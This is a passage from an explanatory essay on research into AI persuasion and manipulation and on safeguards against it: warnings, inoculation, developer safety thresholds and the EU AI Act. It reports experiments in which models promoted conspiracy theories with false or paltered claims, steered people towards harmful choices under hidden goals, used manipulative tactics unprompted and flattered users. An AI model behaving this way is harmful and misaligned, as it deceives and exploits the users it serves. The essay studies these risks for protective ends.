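People rarely noticed the falsehoods. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

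Most political policies have some true arguments on each side, so a persuader can usually argue for either side without inventing any. A false conspiracy theory is harder to argue for honestly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with Americans who were unsure about it, and randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. An earlier version of the paper reported three such experiments with 2,724 people.

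The AI increased belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it reduced it. According to a Korean summary of the paper, *LLM은 음모론을 효과적으로 믿게 만들 수 있다*, belief rose by an average of 13.7 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Those figures come from a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, but the standard version produced nearly the same results. The summary also reports that participants thought the AI that promoted the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information.

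Arguing for the truth still had some advantages. Costello and colleagues found that arguing against a theory produced very large changes in belief more often than promoting one did, and that a later correction could undo the effect of promoting one. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants were asked to write, while promoting one had little effect on them. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe privately.

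When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting the theory. According to the Korean summary, its effectiveness fell by 67%, but it was still just as effective at arguing against the theory. False claims therefore seem to account for most of the model's success in promoting conspiracy theories, even though inventing facts added nothing measurable on ordinary political issues. This is probably because an honest advocate of a tax or transport policy has plenty of true material to use. When the model promoted the theory using only accurate information, part of the remaining effect came from "paltering", or arranging true facts to give a false impression.

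Equal effects in both directions don't show that people reasoned badly. Someone who can't check the facts and thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser has reason to move towards whichever side it argues for, as in the first bookshop experiment.

### Adding manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues told a model to frighten people, make them feel guilty or rush them, which none of the experiments above did. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, how to divide money between two investment funds, or which of two invented food supplements to choose.

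Two versions of the AI had the same kind of hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier fund. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, social pressure, false promises and false urgency. They told the other to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone or inventing information. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. So the model sometimes used manipulative tactics without any instruction to do so. But using them more than three times as often produced little extra persuasion:

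| Topic | Where the instruction to manipulate significantly increased the effect |
|---|---|
| Public policy | On none of the four measures |
| Investment | Strengthening a view that people already leaned towards |
| Health | Reversing people's initial preference |

On investments, the two versions were about equally good at reversing people's views and getting them to stake part of a bonus. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it repetitive, and participants did rate it as less engaging on health.

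Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their views or act on them when the AI had appealed to fear or guilt. People were more likely to change their views when it had disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. As in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, these correlations may partly reflect which people encountered each tactic. For example, a model might use guilt mainly on people who are already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it made them slightly easier to persuade. The researchers also tested many combinations without adjusting for the chance of false positives, and they had to revise the results after finding a data error.

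A smaller experiment compared manipulative agents with an honest one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine making three decisions each. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to respond to emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget and one with hidden subscription costs.

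Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the AI tried to help. Another had the hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics, such as flattery, urgency and diverting attention. The table shows the share of decisions in which people switched to a harmful option, including switches from one harmful option to another.

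| AI agent | Product choices | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal greatly increased harmful choices, and adding the list of tactics did not increase them further. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. But even the agent without the list had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider that person's vulnerabilities before each reply. GPT-4o's training data must also have contained many examples of flattery and false urgency. The experiment therefore compares two manipulative agents, one of which had a written list of tactics.

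The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the list. Each of the two manipulative agents influenced 114 product choices, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about plus or minus 13 percentage points. It is wider if we account for each person having made three of those choices.

The agent with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. In the product conversations, 30% of its replies encouraged people to imagine how happy the option would make them, and 23% drew attention away from its drawbacks. Only 3% created urgency and 4% invented information. Even so, 29% of the people who discussed products with this agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive when asked for their impressions, compared with 13% for the agent without the list. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that explicit tactics might add so little because people can resist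 tactics they notice.

Both studies suggest that telling a capable model to use well-known psychological tactics makes little difference to most outcomes when the model already has a goal and ten turns to pursue it. The tactics may be weak, people may notice them, or the model may already have been using the ones that work. The helpful agent's results show that the last possibility matters. People who talked to it switched to the best product in 32% of decisions, compared with 5% for those who talked to the agent with a hidden goal, so something in that agent's replies was misleading them.

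### Donations and lasting effects

People can change their opinion on a scale without giving anything up, so *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether an AI could also get them to part with money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI was told to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

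The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on seven ways of encouraging donations, from arousing emotion to securing small commitments first. Since it scored higher on all seven, people may have given good ratings to whoever convinced them, so we can't tell from the ratings what worked. The canvassers also had to type, although their usual work depends on speech.

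Facts may be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. The paper cites earlier research in which conversations full of information were relatively poor at getting people to take political action, and an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour.

Most of the change in opinion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The study with debaters and canvassers has the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their opinions again:

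| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the humans' effect was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they found no sign that differences in who replied could explain the AI's remaining lead.

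The effect seems to fade fastest at the beginning. If 60% of it disappeared every month, as it did in the first month of the 2025 study, only about 1% would remain after five months. The AI in the later study kept about a seventh of its effect for at least that long. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, earlier experiments by Costello and other colleagues weakened such beliefs by 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a political debate but may rarely hear counterarguments after learning why a conspiracy theory is wrong.

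### Why more claims persuade people

The experiments with debaters and canvassers leave open three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim may add a little evidence. More claims may make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. Or people may take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, regardless of their content. Whether the AI is exploiting a bias depends on which explanation is right.

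Listeners are right to be moved by claims that are each a separate piece of evidence, but they do not seem to give every claim equal weight. Suppose 12 claims raise someone's confidence from 50% to 60%, which multiplies her odds by 1.5. Another 25 claims of the same strength would raise it to 78%. In the experiment, the unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than the slowed AI, but its effect was only about 4 points larger.

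A sensible listener could give less weight to an AI's later claims, because the AI may put its best claims first and the later ones may overlap with them. Five statistics from the same report on immigration are much weaker evidence than five independent findings. If listeners counted overlapping claims as independent, the AI would be exploiting a bias called correlation neglect. They would also be making a mistake if they forgot that the AI was choosing only the claims that helped its side. An AI that makes false claims is manipulating its listeners even if they reason perfectly about what they hear.

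The idea that the AI needs to find one suitable claim fits the diminishing returns better. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of changing a particular person's mind. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%, and with 37 it is 98%. Tripling the number of claims would then increase the effect by about a third, which is fairly close to what happened. With about five claims, the coached debaters did as well as the slowed AI, so if this idea is right, they were better at choosing claims.

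David Rand, one of the researchers in the conspiracy experiments, describes a similar process in an MIT Sloan article. People believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons, so a persuader needs to know many arguments and find the ones relevant to each person. Such persuasion can be entirely rational. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, giving models the participant's own explanation of their view made the models very little more persuasive. This is only weak evidence against Rand's account, since models without that explanation could still learn people's reasons during the conversation.

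People may also use the number of arguments as a cue. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by giving students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Students with no personal stake in the issue agreed more when given nine arguments, even if the arguments were weak. Students with a personal stake agreed more when given nine strong arguments rather than three, but less when given nine weak arguments rather than three. People therefore seem to rely on the number of arguments when they aren't thinking hard enough to judge their quality.

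Like familiarity, the number of arguments for a claim can be a fair guide to whether it is true in ordinary life, since people usually find nine reasons more easily for a good case than for a bad one. But an AI can write nine reasons for either side in a few seconds, and GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories about as successfully as it argued against them. An AI's ability to produce many arguments for a claim is therefore hardly any evidence that the claim is true. Of the three explanations, counting arguments is the one in which the AI's advantage over humans would come mainly from exploiting a bias.

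The evidence that people respond to the number of claims rather than evaluating each one is mixed. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which fits this idea, but the same could happen if people evaluated every claim carefully and had no way to check it. The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was, so people were not responding only to length. The follow-up offers a little evidence against the idea, because attitudes formed from quick cues tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. That comparison is imprecise, though, because so little of either effect was left to measure.

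An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the number and quality of an AI's claims independently, as Petty and Cacioppo did with written arguments. If 25 true but irrelevant facts about a policy persuaded people as well as 25 relevant ones, people would be responding to the number of claims. If most people changed their opinion a lot after one particular claim and hardly at all after the others, the AI would be persuading them by finding the claim that suited each person. The existing studies can't show when people changed their minds, because they measured opinion only before and after the whole conversation.

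### Strangers and small stakes

These experiments tested short conversations between strangers, usually about politics. The conversations with debaters and canvassers typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a paid study, a person may leave long before an AI has made 37 claims, although a chatbot that someone uses every day can return to a subject many times. The effect that remained several months after one conversation was 1.9 points, and nobody knows whether ten conversations would leave ten times as much or hardly any more.

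The participants also had little to lose. The donations came from a £1 bonus, the fitness trackers were imaginary, and Akbulut and colleagues used invented charities, funds and supplements. These limits are ethically necessary, since researchers can't trick people out of their savings. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, who may be among the easiest people to manipulate.

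Experiments with small stakes probably understate how well manipulative tactics work. False urgency has little force when the deadline applies to an imaginary purchase, and a threat can't frighten someone who knows the study will end in a few minutes. The fraudsters who took $50,000 from Charlotte Cowles relied on hours of fear and secrecy, which none of these experiments tried to reproduce. Manipulative tactics added little to factual conversations about policy, but that result doesn't show that they would add little when a caller claims the police are on their way.

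An AI could also need fewer facts to persuade someone who has used it for a long time. In these studies, the AI had no history with the participants and had to persuade them within the conversation, which favours a persuader with plenty of facts. Someone who has successfully followed a chatbot's advice for a year may accept its next recommendation without asking for supporting facts.

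## What protects people from manipulation

A safeguard can prepare people for a manipulative message, change the circumstances in which they decide, or limit what the AI system does. Researchers have tested warnings and training in many experiments, because these are easy to give to one randomly chosen group and not another. They have much less evidence about waiting periods, second opinions and laws.

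### Warnings and labels

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), an AI label changed the persuasive effect by only 0.1 points (give or take about 2) compared with no label, even though nearly 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. However, people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion.

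Labeling a message as AI-written identifies the writer but not the writer's motive. An ideal reasoner would discount the message because of the label only if AI authorship made its claims less likely to be true or complete. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so ignoring the label did readers little harm.

Warnings about motive seem to work better, at least in political conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before the conversation, some participants read that developers and others can prompt a language model to persuade, and that it may present one side of an issue. Without the warning, opinions moved 8.4 points toward the AI's side. The warning reduced that shift by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Adding which side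 the AI would argue for to the warning made no measurable difference.

The warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion, because some of the 8.4 points were probably not persuasion. The AI usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. The paper is a preprint, and it does not test whether the warning also made people resist an AI that was telling the truth.

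Warning shoppers about sponsored recommendations did not clearly reduce how often they followed them. In another version of the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants learned at the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. Of them, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 percentage points. Ignoring the label was not necessarily a mistake, since a sponsored book can still be good.

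Warnings about flattery have worked less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger banner added that this harms relationships. Both banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot (d between 0.1 and 0.2), but neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt (up to d = 0.2).

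Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warning banners may fail because people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. The banners didn't make people feel any less understood. A warning may also fail because it doesn't supply the other person's side of the quarrel, which the flattering chatbot left out.

Warnings about specific replies have the largest measured effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. After its third reply, about half of them began to see tags on manipulative messages, which they could open to see the relevant words, the name of the tactic and the goal behind it. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal without the tags and 3.3 points with them.

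These tags were unrealistically accurate because they displayed the tactic and goal that Smith and colleagues had instructed the AI to choose before writing each reply. A tool made by anyone else would have to work from the conversation alone. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model agreed with them barely more often than chance (κ between 0.01 and 0.11). The experiment shows what a nearly perfect detector would achieve, and nobody has built one. People who read that an AI is manipulating them may also report less change because they think the researchers expect it.

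### Training people in advance

Training against cognitive biases can have lasting effects. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people either watch a video about common biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, or play a computer game in which they made biased choices and received feedback. Immediately afterwards, the game had reduced biased answers by about 32% and the video by 19%. Two to three months later, the reductions were 24% for the game and 19% for the video.

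Specific instructions help more than general advice to be fair. Charles Lord and colleagues (1984) repeated the death penalty experiment with two new instructions. Asking people to be as unbiased as possible had little effect, but asking them to consider how they would have judged each study if it had reached the opposite result largely removed the bias.

The persuaders in these experiments could not change tactics when one stopped working. Bias training also doesn't teach people to recognise invented statistics, which matters because AI persuaders seem to rely mainly on factual claims.

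Inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion by warning them that someone may try to mislead them, showing them a weakened example and explaining what is wrong with it. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. In the online game *Bad News*, for instance, players learn six common techniques by spreading invented misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation reduced belief in misinformation (d = 0.36) and slightly increased belief in real information (d = 0.20). Inoculation did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share misinformation.

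Researchers dispute whether inoculation training makes people more discerning or just more distrustful. Suppose a reader believes 80% of true news items and 40% of false ones. If the training only makes her demand more evidence before she believes anything, she might believe 71% of the true items and 29% of the false ones. She would reject more falsehoods but be no better at telling true from false. If nine in ten of the items she reads are true, she would misjudge 29 in every 100, up from 22 before the training.

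In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, and found that players called more news false, whether or not it was. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports much the same from new data. This could do serious harm, because someone who rejects sound evidence about a vaccine may refuse it. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from more than 194,000 people and found that they were already better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. General distrust would worsen their more common error, which is doubting true news.

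Two larger analyses reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discernment without increasing general distrust. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more likely to call items false but did not improve discernment. Paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without increasing distrust, so part of the problem may be that people don't try hard enough.

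The two analyses covered different sets of experiments and types of training, which may explain some of their disagreement. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the favourable one, also helped create *Bad News*. Inoculation probably brings a modest gain in discernment at best. An exploratory analysis in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found an improvement of only 0.11 standard deviations on one type of false statement and none on three other types.

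A newer approach tries to protect people without making them generally distrustful. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies found in fact-checked falsehoods, and reminded them that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. In an experiment with 749 Americans, who rated true claims and AI-written false ones, the lesson did not change belief in true claims. On average, it did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones (d = 0.15), but on unfamiliar topics it widened the gap between their ratings of the two by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale.

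The effects of inoculation also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested the *Bad News* game and a text that prepared people for a misleading petition about climate science. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d.

| Training | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
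|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Text, read again after 8 days | – | – | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant |

How long the effect lasted depended mostly on how much people remembered, and less on how motivated they were to resist. A second reading clearly improved their memory, but the rise in resistance from 0.28 to 0.48 could be due to chance.

Most of these studies tested short, fixed messages such as headlines. An AI in conversation can answer the objections people learned in training, or switch to a claim the training didn't cover.

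### Delay, separate checks and second opinions

A cooling-off period lets people reverse a decision after the pressure has gone. Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and an American rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. The delay gives people time to think and ask others, but it also slows down those who had good reasons for their decision.

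A right to cancel helps only customers who come to doubt the seller. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, surveyed American sellers in 2014 and found that customers rarely used this right, either because most were satisfied or because they still believed what the seller had told them. An automatic hold on a payment applies whether or not the customer has doubts.

Experiments with AI persuaders have not directly tested a waiting period. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 60% of the change in political opinion had disappeared after a month, so much of an AI's influence could outlast a 14-day period. A waiting period also would not help someone who has already voted or sent an angry message to a friend, because neither can be taken back.

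Checking through a separate channel means contacting the supposed speaker in a way that the persuader doesn't control, such as calling the bank on the number printed on the card. This can verify the speaker's identity even when a voice has been cloned or a logo stolen. It takes a few minutes, and it would have exposed the callers who took Charlotte Cowles's savings. Nobody has good figures for how often frightened people remember to do it. It also doesn't protect against a persuader that is honest about its identity. A shopper who called the bookshop would confirm that the chatbot was genuine but wouldn't learn about its secret preference.

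A second person can supply knowledge and calm that the target lacks, but only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of every 100 misleading recommendations:

| Their errors | Misleading recommendations that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4 |
| Half of each reviewer's errors come from a false report that both trust | 11 |
| Identical | 20 |

In the middle row, both reviewers miss the ten recommendations that rest on the false report. Each also misses ten of the other 90, and they will have about one of these misses in common. When two reviewers make identical errors, the second catches nothing the first missed and only adds confidence.

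A second reviewer also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good recommendations, and their errors are independent, a target who rejects anything that either reviewer objects to will reject 19% of good recommendations. She also has to tell somebody about private matters such as her money, her health or a quarrel.

An independent AI adviser is cheaper than a human one and always available. Sinan Can Demir consulted one when an AI agent's fake accounts made him doubt his own warning about malicious code. But different language models often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learn from similar data. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model may also repeat a mistake that comes from the user. For example, someone who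 describes a quarrel only from her own side may get approval from both models.

A lesson on persuasion strategies can help an AI adviser judge unfamiliar claims, but it can also make the adviser distrust claims in general. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to answer as various simulated Americans and rate claims about events after its training. It rated a true claim above a false one 68% of the time without the lesson and about 81% of the time with it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling true claims from false ones when it received the lesson without a reminder that persuasive claims can be true, because it rated true claims lower.

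### Changing and testing the system

A developer can require a model to use only accurate information. Costello and colleagues found that this requirement greatly weakened a model's case for conspiracy theories without weakening its case against them. Under the requirement, how strong an argument sounds again reflects how good it is, but only if the model can identify which claims are accurate. The model can still select true facts that favour one side, and an operator who controls its instructions can remove the requirement.

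Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. These figures come from the company's own tests, which measured the model's behavior and not whether users judged their own conduct more accurately.

A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose some users, since people tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Reducing flattery may also conflict with making the chatbot friendly. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lujain Ibrahim and two colleagues found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In their study of warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could describe several points of view, or ask questions that help the user think, before it takes a side.

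Tests before release can reveal how manipulative a model is, but each kind of test has limits. An automatic test can count manipulative tactics without showing whether they work. Tests on simulated users can mislead, since Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real people.

In the same study, participants in India also responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model only on Americans may therefore learn little about its effects elsewhere. Tests on average users can also miss a model that manipulates only vulnerable people, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

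### Developers' thresholds

The leading AI developers differ in how they treat manipulation in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be reasonably likely to result. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro using the methods of Akbulut and colleagues and concluded that it had not reached the threshold. That conclusion relies heavily on judgement, because an experiment with bonuses of a few dollars can't directly show whether a model could cause severe harm.

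OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the first version, published in December 2023, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

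The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion. The company addresses manipulation mainly in the principles it trains its models to follow. Under these principles, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Nobody has compared how much manipulation the three approaches prevent.

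The difference is smaller in practice because all three companies signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

### European law

The EU AI Act is the broadest law aimed specifically at manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To prove a violation, an authority has to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led or could lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness or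 grief. A violation of this provision also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

Both provisions apply if distorting behaviour is either the aim or the effect of the system. A company therefore can't escape them just by showing that nobody intended the manipulation and that its chatbot learned it from users' approval.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on these bans, published in February 2025, explain that significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from the bans if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A chatbot that steered a shopper to the wrong novel would almost certainly not cause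 significant harm, but one that persuaded her to hand over $50,000 probably would. The outcome is less clear for a chatbot that cost ten million people a few euros each. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small individual harms can add up to a large one for society.

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the bans, and no authority had announced a fine under either ban by the end of that year. Existing laws have produced results sooner. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, though for breaking privacy rules rather than for manipulation. No one has yet measured how much manipulation the AI Act has prevented.

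### When protection blocks good persuasion

Protecting people from influence can also deprive them of useful advice. Suppose 80% of persuasive conversations move people 10 points towards the truth and 20% move them 10 points away from it. On average, people move 6 points towards the truth. A warning that halves the effect of every conversation reduces this to 3 points, while the same warning shown only in the misleading conversations raises it to 7. Orchinik and Rand's general warning would therefore do harm if most AI persuasion is accurate and help if most of it is not.

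Another objection is that such protection is paternalistic because it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Adults may want an emotional appeal to help them stop smoking, or a chatbot that takes their side after a bad day. The objection is strongest against measures that restrict what people may hear. It is weaker against a rule that sellers must reveal their goals, because that gives people information and limits only what sellers can hide.

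In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a compromise they called asymmetric paternalism, in which a rule is easier to justify if it greatly helps people who would otherwise make a mistake and burdens others very little. They gave cooling-off periods as an example. By this standard, it is reasonable to hold a large first payment to a stranger for a day, but not to hold every payment.

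Accuracy requirements raise a harder problem, because someone has to decide what is accurate. A developer that trains its model to avoid false claims also decides which disputed claims count as false, and applies that decision in millions of conversations. If the developer is wrong, every user gets the same error, and asking the model again will not correct it. The danger is smaller for claims that anyone can check, such as a product's price or the result of a published trial, than for political questions on which experts disagree.
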